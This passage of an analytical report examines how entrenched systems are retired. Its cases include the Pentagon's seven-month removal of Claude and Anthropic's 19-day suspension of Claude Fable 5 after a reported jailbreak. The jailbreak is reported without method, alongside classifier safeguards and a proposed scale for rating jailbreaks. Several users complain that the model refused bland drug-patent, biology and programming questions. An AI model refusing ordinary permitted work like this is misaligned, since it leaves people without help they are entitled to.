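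Having several models also doesn't automatically provide a fallback. If an office builds its workflows around ChatGPT and never tests them with Gemini, it will face much of the same work when ChatGPT is removed. To switch quickly, it would have to keep a second model certified, connected and tested, and pay for that even in years when it doesn't need it.

Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". He was defending his own policy. But the contractor had complained about Grok in March, and the replacements had improved since then, so both men could have been right about the models they had seen.

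Other officials spoke anonymously to Vincent (2026) for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. One used GenAI.mil for everything possible and refused to look at work that staff had not run through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. That official blamed the GenAI.mil portal rather than its models. The portal offered no API, could not be used to build agents and didn't connect to email, which would have slowed Claude down too.

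### How much had moved by the autumn

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026). He said the rest would follow by the end of the month and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago".

His figure is useful but rough, because it could be a share of systems, users or requests, and these shares might differ widely. The last tenth may also have contained the hardest cases.

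The claim about Maven is harder to assess. In March, Palantir still had to rebuild parts of the platform, and in June the department was still testing replacements on classified systems. Maven could have moved over the summer, or ahead of the others because it was so important, but "months ago" leaves little time for the long certification people had predicted.

*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report of October 6, cites the BBC as saying that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. It says this happened about two months later than planned because Claude was built into so many systems, but the original target was the end of August, so the delay was closer to five weeks. The report mentions that Claude had run in Maven but doesn't say when it stopped. If Michael was right that Maven moved off Claude early, other systems must have caused the delay.

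The whole removal took a little over seven months, missing Hegseth's original deadline but roughly meeting the one Davies set in April. It was also much faster than the 12 to 18 months Saunders described for replacing one whole system with another. Reviewers may have needed less time to approve a new model inside software they had already certified, and orders from the defense secretary probably gave the work priority. Some of the work may also have become unnecessary, since an office that returned to Excel would count as finished without replacing Claude.

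### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27, the date of Hegseth's original deadline. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process, according to a CNN report quoted by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. Her order permanently blocked the blacklist but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. The phase-out therefore continued.

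The federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that hears challenges under the second law, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The Pentagon could reduce the risk of a supplier's restrictions stopping work that people have come to rely on by choosing a supplier with fewer restrictions or by keeping a tested fallback, which would also protect against ordinary breakdowns.

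Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. On October 13 it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). They called the designation a pretext, partly because the department had announced the punishment on social media before producing any formal justification. They also warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

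In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to hear the case. A victory could help Anthropic win back contractors who dropped Claude because of the label. It would be unlikely to bring Claude back to the Pentagon soon, because even Lin's ruling let the department choose its own suppliers, and a return would require connecting and testing Claude again.

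## Claude Fable 5: switched off in a day

The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude. By contrast, Anthropic cut off every customer from Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, within five hours of receiving a government order in June 2026. The model had been public for three days and stayed off for 19 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
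| June 11 | Amazon tells US officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive covering both models |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all customers |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

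### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which helps people defend computer systems but could also help attackers. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies.

Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When they flagged a request, such as one about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also acknowledged that probably no developer could prevent every jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards.

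### From a warning to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

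Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat without giving details, but Anthropic left them running.

The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model and warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline.

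### Why Americans lost access too

The order didn't forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but it did cover foreign nationals in the United States. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which the law firm Steptoe explains is called a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to an Indian engineer working in Seattle just as it did to one in Mumbai, and it also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

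According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check in real time which users were foreign, so it suspended access for everyone.

Checking the passports of Anthropic's own customers might not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that people can also reach a model through other companies' software. For example, if an American firm sells an accounting program that sends its users' questions to Fable 5 through the API, Anthropic sees one American customer, but the people typing the questions could be of any nationality.

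The partial return on June 26 was easier to administer because the government approved particular organisations. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

### Whether the danger justified it

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and officials issued the order reluctantly. Sacks also denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon's dispute with the company (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

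Officials considered this model more dangerous than others on the market. The news site Semafor reported that they also suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed nothing that other public models couldn't provide. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and knew of no harm. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt" the release of new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

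Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's research and thought the government's response was disproportionate. Anthropic later reported that every model it had tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result. Neither account settles the matter, because Anthropic was defending its own product and had chosen to share the research with Moussouris. But the government has not published the directive or a specific national security finding (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*), so outsiders have little evidence to weigh against these accounts.

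Judging by the public evidence, this jailbreak was probably minor. The government's argument for a pause was stronger than its claim about the jailbreak. Someone had found a way past the safeguards within three days, and nobody could be sure that the next jailbreak would be as limited. A pause is also least disruptive when customers have had little time to build on the model.

### What customers did without it

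Developers found automated jobs frozen halfway, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its Copilot programming assistant the same day but kept Opus 4.8 and other Claude models. Developers who had been testing Fable 5 for their products went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or older Claude models, The Next Web reported. Subscribers also lost access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had planned to include in their subscriptions until June 22.

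Security teams protested most publicly. Two days after the shutdown, more than 100 executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to reverse it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said defenders had limited time to strengthen their systems before attackers could make full use of such models. If that's right, the suspension also reduced safety, mostly through the loss of Mythos 5.

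Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals had been using Fable 5, and politicians in several European countries called for AI that a foreign government couldn't turn off. Their concern was reasonable, but a hospital could hardly have come to depend on a model in three days.

Even customers with another model available could not always switch immediately. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their contracts, internal policies or regulators required a new review before the switch. Gartner told companies to pause work that couldn't tolerate lower quality rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback.

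### Programmers kept up their pace

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best evidence on how customers coped. It followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 before the suspension and compared the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they made with the number made by 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Anthropic's Claude Code can credit the model that helped write each pull request.

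In the three days when Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests that credited Claude named that model. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. The developers did not slow down, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it returned.

Hua also measured the share of pull requests that developers merged, or added to the project, within seven days. Using the same difference-in-differences method as Navarrete's study of COBOL, Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so there may have been no effect.

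This doesn't prove that the two models were equally useful. More than 90% of these developers' pull requests were merged before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample Hua examined more closely, authors merged 95% of pull requests themselves, so a merge is weak evidence of quality. The study also can't show whether tasks took longer with Opus 4.8, or whether developers put off their hardest work until Fable 5 came back.

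These developers were also better placed than most users to cope with losing the model. People who try a model within three days of its release are probably used to switching, and all of them had worked without this one the week before.

Many did not go back to Fable 5 immediately. In the two weeks after its return, 26.9% of the group's pull requests that credited Claude named Fable 5. That figure is somewhat misleading, because a third of those pull requests named no model, and most of that third came from one developer. Among those that did name a model, Fable 5's share was about 41%, still half of what it had been.

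Some customers may have left their new arrangements in place. The software company Cosmic told customers in its notice *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that any work it had rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there until they changed the setting. Anthropic had also released another model, Sonnet 5, on June 30, and Fable 5 came back with new restrictions. Even a short withdrawal can therefore reduce use of a model after it returns.

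### What changed before the return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and sends them to Opus 4.8. Testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

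Some users noticed the extra caution. A writer for Steptoe had already seen Fable 5 refuse bland questions about drug patents and found it "even touchier than before" after its return. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported similar complaints about the model's handling of biology and programming questions. Subscribers also objected to limits on how much they could use the model before paying extra, and Anthropic delayed those charges until after July 12.

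Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed scale is based on how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

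Such a scale might have made the June dispute easier to resolve. Anthropic and the government agreed that a jailbreak existed but had no shared standard for how serious one had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Even with a scale, they could still score the same jailbreak differently.

Anthropic released an improved version, Fable 5.1, on September 1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

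### Why this model was easy to stop

Fable 5 was a hosted model, so shutting it down was simple. Getting Anthropic to act took longer. The company resisted requests to withdraw the model throughout the afternoon, then complied within five hours once it faced a legal order and possible penalties. The case is good evidence that a provider can switch off a hosted model quickly, but weaker evidence that it would choose to, especially if it thought the danger was exaggerated.

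Customers could also fall back on Opus 4.8, which was already answering the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. If the order had covered every Claude model, they would have had to switch to another company's models, and some would have had to rewrite the software that connected to Claude. Anthropic still had the model, so it could reverse the shutdown once the government agreed, whereas TSB had no old system to return to when its new one failed.

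Most importantly, Fable 5 was new, so most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before, even without the usual 60 days' notice. The case can't show how a business that had built on Fable 5 for a year would have coped. The Pentagon had used Claude for about 15 months and had far more to rebuild.

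## What decides whether a system can be retired

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 within five hours of an order, while the IRS has been trying to replace its master file since 2009. The table compares the eight cases, with separate rows for the two core systems at the IRS and TSB.

| System | Who wanted it gone | Who could stop it | Notice | Fallback | Who bore the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
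| Windows XP | Microsoft | Each PC's owner | Over 6 years | Newer Windows, except for some equipment | Customers who paid for support or went without patches | Slow decline, with free patches in 2017 and 2019 |
| Windows 10 | Microsoft | Each PC's owner | Several years | Windows 11, if the hardware allowed | Customers, through fees, new PCs or missing patches | Most business PCs moved; households got extra time |
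| Flash | Adobe and browser makers | Adobe, through a date check | Over 3 years for end of support | HTML5, where owners had converted their content | Organisations that still needed it | Retired, with some workarounds |
| COBOL benefit systems | State agencies | The states | No fixed deadline | None | Claimants and local businesses | Still in use in 28 states in 2020 |
| IRS master file | The IRS | The IRS | Deadlines that kept moving | None yet for the whole file | Taxpayers | Still in use |
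| TSB's old system | TSB | TSB and Lloyds | A target missed once | None after the move | TSB and its customers | Replaced, after a serious failure |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI | None, then 15 days | GPT-5 models, which some users rejected | Attached users | Retired after a six-month reprieve |
| Claude at the Pentagon | The defense secretary | The Pentagon | 6 months, later extended | None on classified networks at first | Staff, contractors and Anthropic | Reportedly gone in about 7 months |
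| Claude Fable 5 | The US government | Anthropic | Under 5 hours | Older Claude models and rivals | Customers and Anthropic | Off for 19 days |

Of the factors in the table, having a working fallback best fits the outcomes. The states and the IRS had the power to shut down their own computers at any time, but they couldn't retire them because they had no other way to pay benefits or process tax returns. The length of notice doesn't explain the outcomes well, since many of XP's owners weren't ready after years to prepare, while programmers who lost Fable 5 without warning kept up their pace.

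This evidence is only suggestive, because nine rows are too few to separate the possible explanations. The AI models may have been easier to withdraw because the provider hosted them, because substitutes existed, or because they were the youngest systems and people had had little time to build on them.

### Why people stay with an old system

Economists distinguish two sources of lock-in, switching costs and network effects. Switching costs arise when a customer would have to repeat investments with a new seller, as Klemperer (2005) explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*. The prompts and workflows that Pentagon developers had built around Claude are an example of such investments. A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

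Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how network effects and similar advantages could leave a whole market with the worse of two technologies. People in the model arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it. These are some of the payoffs from one of Arthur's examples, as given by Puffert, in *Path Dependence*:

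| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person would get 10 from A or 4 from B, so they choose A. That makes A slightly better for the second person, while B still offers 4. After 90 people have chosen A, the next person can get 19 from A or 4 from B. If the first 90 had all chosen B, that person could have had 31 from B, so the group ended up worse off even though everyone chose sensibly.

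A small incentive doesn't help at this point, because a newcomer would need a subsidy of more than 15 to choose B. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur compared the problem to an island where everyone drives on one side of the road. Offering individual drivers a little money to switch sides probably wouldn't change anything.

Arthur assumed that nobody owned or promoted the technologies, but Microsoft owned both Windows 10 and Windows 11, so it could make the new one free for eligible PCs and charge for staying on the old one. Switching costs are probably the better explanation for most of the systems in the table. A hospital kept XP because its scanner required it, regardless of what other hospitals used.

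*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how lock-in gives vendors profitable power over their customers. Lock-in works against a vendor that wants to retire a product, because the switching costs that kept customers from leaving for a competitor now keep them from moving to the vendor's own replacement.

An old system can also outlast all its original parts. Puffert's example is the standard railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which comes from horse-drawn coal carts. None of the early equipment survives, but the gauge does, because railways replaced worn track to fit the existing trains and worn trains to fit the existing track. Similarly, New Jersey put a new claims website in front of its old mainframe benefit system. The website had to work with the mainframe, so replacing the mainframe would mean changing the website too.

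### Whether lock-in is overstated

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that keeping an old technology is a market failure only if a better outcome was feasible and worth its full cost, including the cost of getting everyone to change. A firm is behaving efficiently if it keeps an old machine because running it costs less than buying and running a new one. By that standard, a hospital may be right to keep a scanner that runs Windows XP until it wears out, provided the hospital can protect it from attack.

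Their best-known dispute concerns the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued that typists were stuck with it even though the later Dvorak keyboard was much better. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for a dramatic advantage came from dubious experiments. They cited studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6%, while the design expert Donald Norman estimated about 10%, according to Puffert. At either figure, the gain may be too small to justify retraining.

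Laboratory results that seemed to support the sceptics depend on the payoffs used in the experiment. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had volunteers choose between competing platforms, some of which had a head start. The volunteers never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty runs, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012) and got the same result, but it disappeared when they raised some payoffs for combinations of choices that players shouldn't settle on. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about markets in general, and weaker evidence about an agency with decades of code to convert.

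Britain's coal wagons are a better test, because replacing them would clearly have saved money. Until the middle of the 20th century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons, many of which belonged to the mines. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the railways had to carry the old wagons or compensate their owners, and would have saved little until most of the wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government had nationalised the mines and the railways. Another researcher defended the small wagons as convenient for coal users, though Scott found that few users benefited.

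Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that changing the ownership rules also had a cost that Scott didn't measure. Even so, the case shows how a replacement can be worthwhile for society and still not happen, because whoever paid for it would get too little of the benefit. The state benefit agencies were in much the same position.

Hosted services can be hard to leave too. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. Its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) attributes this to fees for moving data out, incompatible features and staff skills that don't transfer. Low switching could also mean that customers are content, and many told the CMA that switching wasn't worth it. But the CMA concluded that the barriers to switching were harming competition.

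Some of the barriers are falling. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop the data fees for British customers who switch. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work "at least to a degree". If they do, leaving all kinds of old systems may become easier, though agents can't recertify a scanner or supply a rule that nobody wrote down.

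### Retirements that mostly worked

Failures get more attention than successful replacements, so the cases in the table are not a fair sample. The Dalian railway depot became famous because it lost its screens, while organisations that replaced Flash on time had nothing to report. Sabadell had moved seven banks to its own system before it tried to move TSB. If all seven moves went well, it failed once in eight attempts, but accounts of the TSB disaster concentrate on the failure.

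Replacing a large core system is risky, even allowing for the extra attention that failures get. The Century Foundation's count of state unemployment projects included those that never made the news, and most had still failed or run into trouble. There is no similar count for software in general, so we don't know what share of all retirements fail. Comparing the failures with successful retirements can still help show which features of the failures mattered.

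**Internet Explorer** had about 95% of the browser market at its peak in the early 2000s, according to HotHardware's *Once The Dominant Web Browser, Internet Explorer Goes Into Retirement*. In May 2021 Microsoft announced that it would end support for the last version on most ordinary editions of Windows 10 in June 2022. Redmondmag's *Internet Explorer 11 Disablement* (2023) reported that Microsoft had planned to disable the browser permanently on the day support ended, but relented and waited until February 2023. After that, anyone who clicked the old icon got Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, with their browsing data already transferred.

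Many companies had internal websites that worked only in Internet Explorer, so Microsoft built the old browser's engine into Edge as "IE mode". Companies could list the sites that needed it and keep using them. Microsoft promised to support this mode until at least 2029 and to give a year's notice before ending it (VanAelstyn, 2021, *Internet Explorer 11 desktop app retirement FAQ*). It also advised companies to disable the old browser for a small group of employees first, fix whatever broke, and then disable it for others.

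The retirement was only partial. Microsoft removed the browser for most users, but it kept the old engine, which organisations depended on, and still has to patch it. It also exempted Windows Server, the long-term editions of Windows 10 and an edition for the Chinese government.

**Python 2**, a version of a popular programming language, took much longer to retire. Python 3 came out in December 2008 and couldn't run much of the existing code. That year, the volunteers who maintain the language said they would end support for Python 2 in 2015. By 2014 many people still hadn't switched to Python 3, so the volunteers extended the date to January 1, 2020, according to their notice *Sunsetting Python 2*.

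This was a network effect of the kind Arthur described. Programmers rely on libraries, packages of code that other people have written, and didn't want to move to Python 3 until their libraries supported it. The libraries' maintainers didn't want to support two versions while most users were still on Python 2. Digithead's Lab Notebook, a programmer's blog, credits tools such as "six" and "future" with breaking the deadlock by letting the same code run on both versions, so a library could support Python 3 without dropping its Python 2 users.

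Later releases of Python 3 also made such code easier to write. *(Looking for) A Retrospective on the Move to Python 3* (Coghlan, 2018) quotes one developer who wished those features had been there from the start. In a 2018 reply in the same discussion, Victor Stinner, who works on Python itself, called the lack of a "smooth and *slow* transition" its largest failure. Mercurial, a tool for tracking changes to code, first supported Python 3 in November 2019, eight weeks before the deadline (Szorc, 2020, *Mercurial's Journey to and Reflections on Python 3*).

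The volunteers kept to the second deadline. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, had ruled out even security patches after that date, in a message quoted in Changelog's *Python 2 EOL will be 2020-01-01*. The volunteers published one last version in April 2020, with only fixes made before the deadline, and left paid support to outside companies.

Sargent's *Report* noted that the share of Python developers using Python 2 fell from 25% in 2017 to 10% in 2019 in an annual survey. The share was 6% in 2020 and 7% in 2022, according to Slashdot's *7% of Python Developers Are Still Using Python 2, Annual Survey Finds*. Most of the measured decline therefore came before support for Python 2 ended. The survey probably misses some old programs, such as a company's ten-year-old script that nobody touches, because it recruits through Python's official channels and counts developers rather than software.

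Both retirements had long notice periods and a postponed deadline, as did several of the failures. More notably, people could move to the new product without first converting all their old work. Klemperer recommends that governments cautiously favour compatibility because it lets customers change supplier without losing the benefits of a large network. Compatibility has the same advantage in a retirement, but somebody has to maintain the compatible part for years.

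### How much notice to give

Suppose a provider discovers that a widely used system is doing harm. Keeping it running prolongs the harm, but abruptly withdrawing it hurts the people who depend on it. A simple model, created for this report with invented numbers, illustrates the trade-off.

Let *h* be the harm the system does each month, *D* the harm that immediate withdrawal would do, and *n* the notice in months. The harm from withdrawal shrinks as users prepare, at a speed set by *τ*: after *τ* months, about 37% of it remains. Total harm is:

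$$H(n) = hn + D e^{-n/\tau}$$

The best notice period is the point at which waiting a little longer would do as much harm as it prevents. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

$$n = \tau \ln\left(\frac{D}{h\tau}\right)$$

If *hτ* is at least as large as *D*, any delay does more harm than good, so the provider should withdraw the system at once. The table uses *D* = 100 and *τ* = 6 months.

| Harm per month | Best notice | Harm during notice | Harm from withdrawal | Total |
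|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 17 months | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| 10 | About 3 months | 31 | 60 | 91 |
| 20 | None | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A patch that cuts the monthly harm from 10 to 1 lengthens the best notice period from 3 months to 17. Because the system is now safer, the provider can keep it running for longer and give users more time to prepare, and total harm falls from 91 to 23. But if the patch doesn't work and the system still does 10 units of harm a month, waiting 17 months brings the total to about 175.

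A good fallback, by contrast, favors earlier withdrawal. If it reduces *D* from 100 to 20, immediate withdrawal is best whenever the monthly harm exceeds about 3.3. At a monthly harm of 10, the total falls from 91 to 20. This fits the experience with Fable 5, whose users could return to an older model.

The model fails when users ignore the notice. Suppose half of the 100 units of harm would fall on people who do nothing until the system stops. With a monthly harm of 10, the best notice period drops from 3 months to none, because waiting helps too few people to justify the harm. With a monthly harm of 1, it drops to about 13 months and total harm rises from 23 to 69. More notice would not help the people who ignore it, but a brief trial shutdown might. Customers who expect another extension, as some XP users may have after 2017, also have little reason to prepare.

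Other users can't prepare, however seriously they take the deadline. A hospital may be unable to afford a new scanner, and a GPT-4o user may accept no other model. The formula also adds everyone's harm together, so it can produce a long notice period that suits a system's paying customers while the system continues to harm other people. A provider would also have to estimate *h* and *D* before acting, which could be especially hard for a dominant AI model with users in many industries.

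## Could a dominant AI model become too embedded to withdraw?

Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 within hours, but few customers had had time to build on it. A model that hospitals and banks had used for years would be harder to withdraw, because each would have to replace or retest whatever it had built around the model. If enough customers were in that position, the provider might decide that switching the model off would do more harm than leaving a serious flaw in place.

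### What ties a product to one model

Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to read customers' letters and send each one to the right department. Its staff adjust the model's instructions, called a prompt, until the answers are in the format the bank's other software expects. They also collect test letters, many chosen because the model once got them wrong. Another model may need different wording and make mistakes that none of the test letters would reveal.

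Some customers fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples, and they can't transfer the result to a different model. OpenAI plans to end new training jobs on January 6, 2027 for the remaining users of its self-service fine-tuning. When OpenAI later retires the model they fine-tuned, these users may have to train a replacement elsewhere.

Small differences between an old model and its replacement can add up in agents, which use a model to carry out a series of steps with other software. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe Tursio, their company's tool for searching business databases in plain English. Tursio makes an average of 33 requests to AI models for each question. If a new model made an uncaught error in one request in 1,000, and the errors were independent, about 3% of questions would involve at least one error.

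Approvals add more work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model changes, which also helps a company document why it accepted the new model or went back to the old one. Rerunning the tests is a sensible precaution, but it slows down switching models in an emergency.

### What breaks when the model changes

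In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions tested expert knowledge, hard mathematics and the ability to follow detailed instructions. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they asked each model every question 50 times, collecting 135,000 answers in total. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

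GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4 in all three areas, but it did reliably worse on between 5% and 8.3% of the questions in each. On following instructions, the average rose by only 1.9 points, with GPT-5.5 doing reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%. A bank that looked only at the average would not know whether GPT-5.5 did worse on the bank's own task.

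The score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost all of this drop disappeared when Xu and Wu used looser scoring that ignored small differences in format. A person may not notice an extra line at the top of an answer, but it can break a program that expects an exact format. The mathematics score fell too, by 4.1 points, so format wasn't the only problem.

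These rates are probably higher than they would be in most products. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models still got many answers wrong, and fewer answers would change on an easier task such as sorting letters.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a larger loss on a narrower task, judging whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28% of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right. The prompt can matter as much as the model. An upgrade of Google's Gemini Flash lost 4.8% of the correct judgments with that same prompt and 11.5% with another. These figures don't count the older model's errors that the newer one corrected, so the newer model could still be better overall.

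Two companies have described moving real products to newer models. One of them, Tursio, found that its software passed all of the company's own tests with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5. The newer models sometimes made errors such as misreading a column named TIMES_LATE as a measure of time, or adding remarks that the software couldn't process. After Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts with more explicit instructions, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The first comparison favoured the old model because the company had refined its prompts for that model.

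Verint, which sells customer service software, had an easier time replacing its model. Its question-answering tool handles 5.3 million chats a month and used Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) started with 11 models that had passed the company's checks on matters such as privacy, licensing and cost. They rejected two that couldn't reliably produce the required format, three that weren't clearly more accurate than the old model and one that was too slow.

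Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for most of the work and an Amazon model for requests that included files. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the two test sets was an estimated 6 to 10 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku's. The old prompt worked about as well as the new versions the team tried. Verint's prompts needed less work than Tursio's, perhaps because Verint's software mostly produced prose for people to read, while Tursio's had to turn answers into precise database commands.

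### Many projects move after the shutdown

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied what happened to software on GitHub when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. Kim searched for code changes that moved a project off a retiring model, matched 5,139 of them to official announcements and had two people check a sample of 300. For models already shut down, an estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date.

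Only some of the 82% were repairs. Reviewers classed 40% of the late moves in the checked sample as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes and most of the rest as tidying up, so roughly a third of all moves were repairs made after the shutdown. That estimate leaves out projects that stopped working and never recovered, which Kim could not count.

In about 8% of the genuine moves, the software had hidden the error, in one case by identifying every dog as a golden retriever. Only 27% of the late moves came within a month of the shutdown.

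Most changes were small. Products that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of 6 added lines of code, compared with 63 for agents and 693 for products with fine-tuned models, though the last figure comes from only 62 cases. Lines of code also don't measure the time spent testing.

Longer notice seemed to help, but the evidence is mixed. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, only 13% of moves came late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. Leaving the Assistants API also required rewriting code, though, which may have encouraged people to plan, and 97% of moves from another OpenAI model were late despite six months' notice. Experience didn't seem to help much. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of moves were late both the first time and afterwards, although later repairs came sooner.

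### How many customers would move at once

User counts, such as ChatGPT's hundreds of millions, give some idea of how concentrated AI use is, but they don't show how many hospitals or banks depend on the same version of a model, or whether those institutions have a substitute ready.

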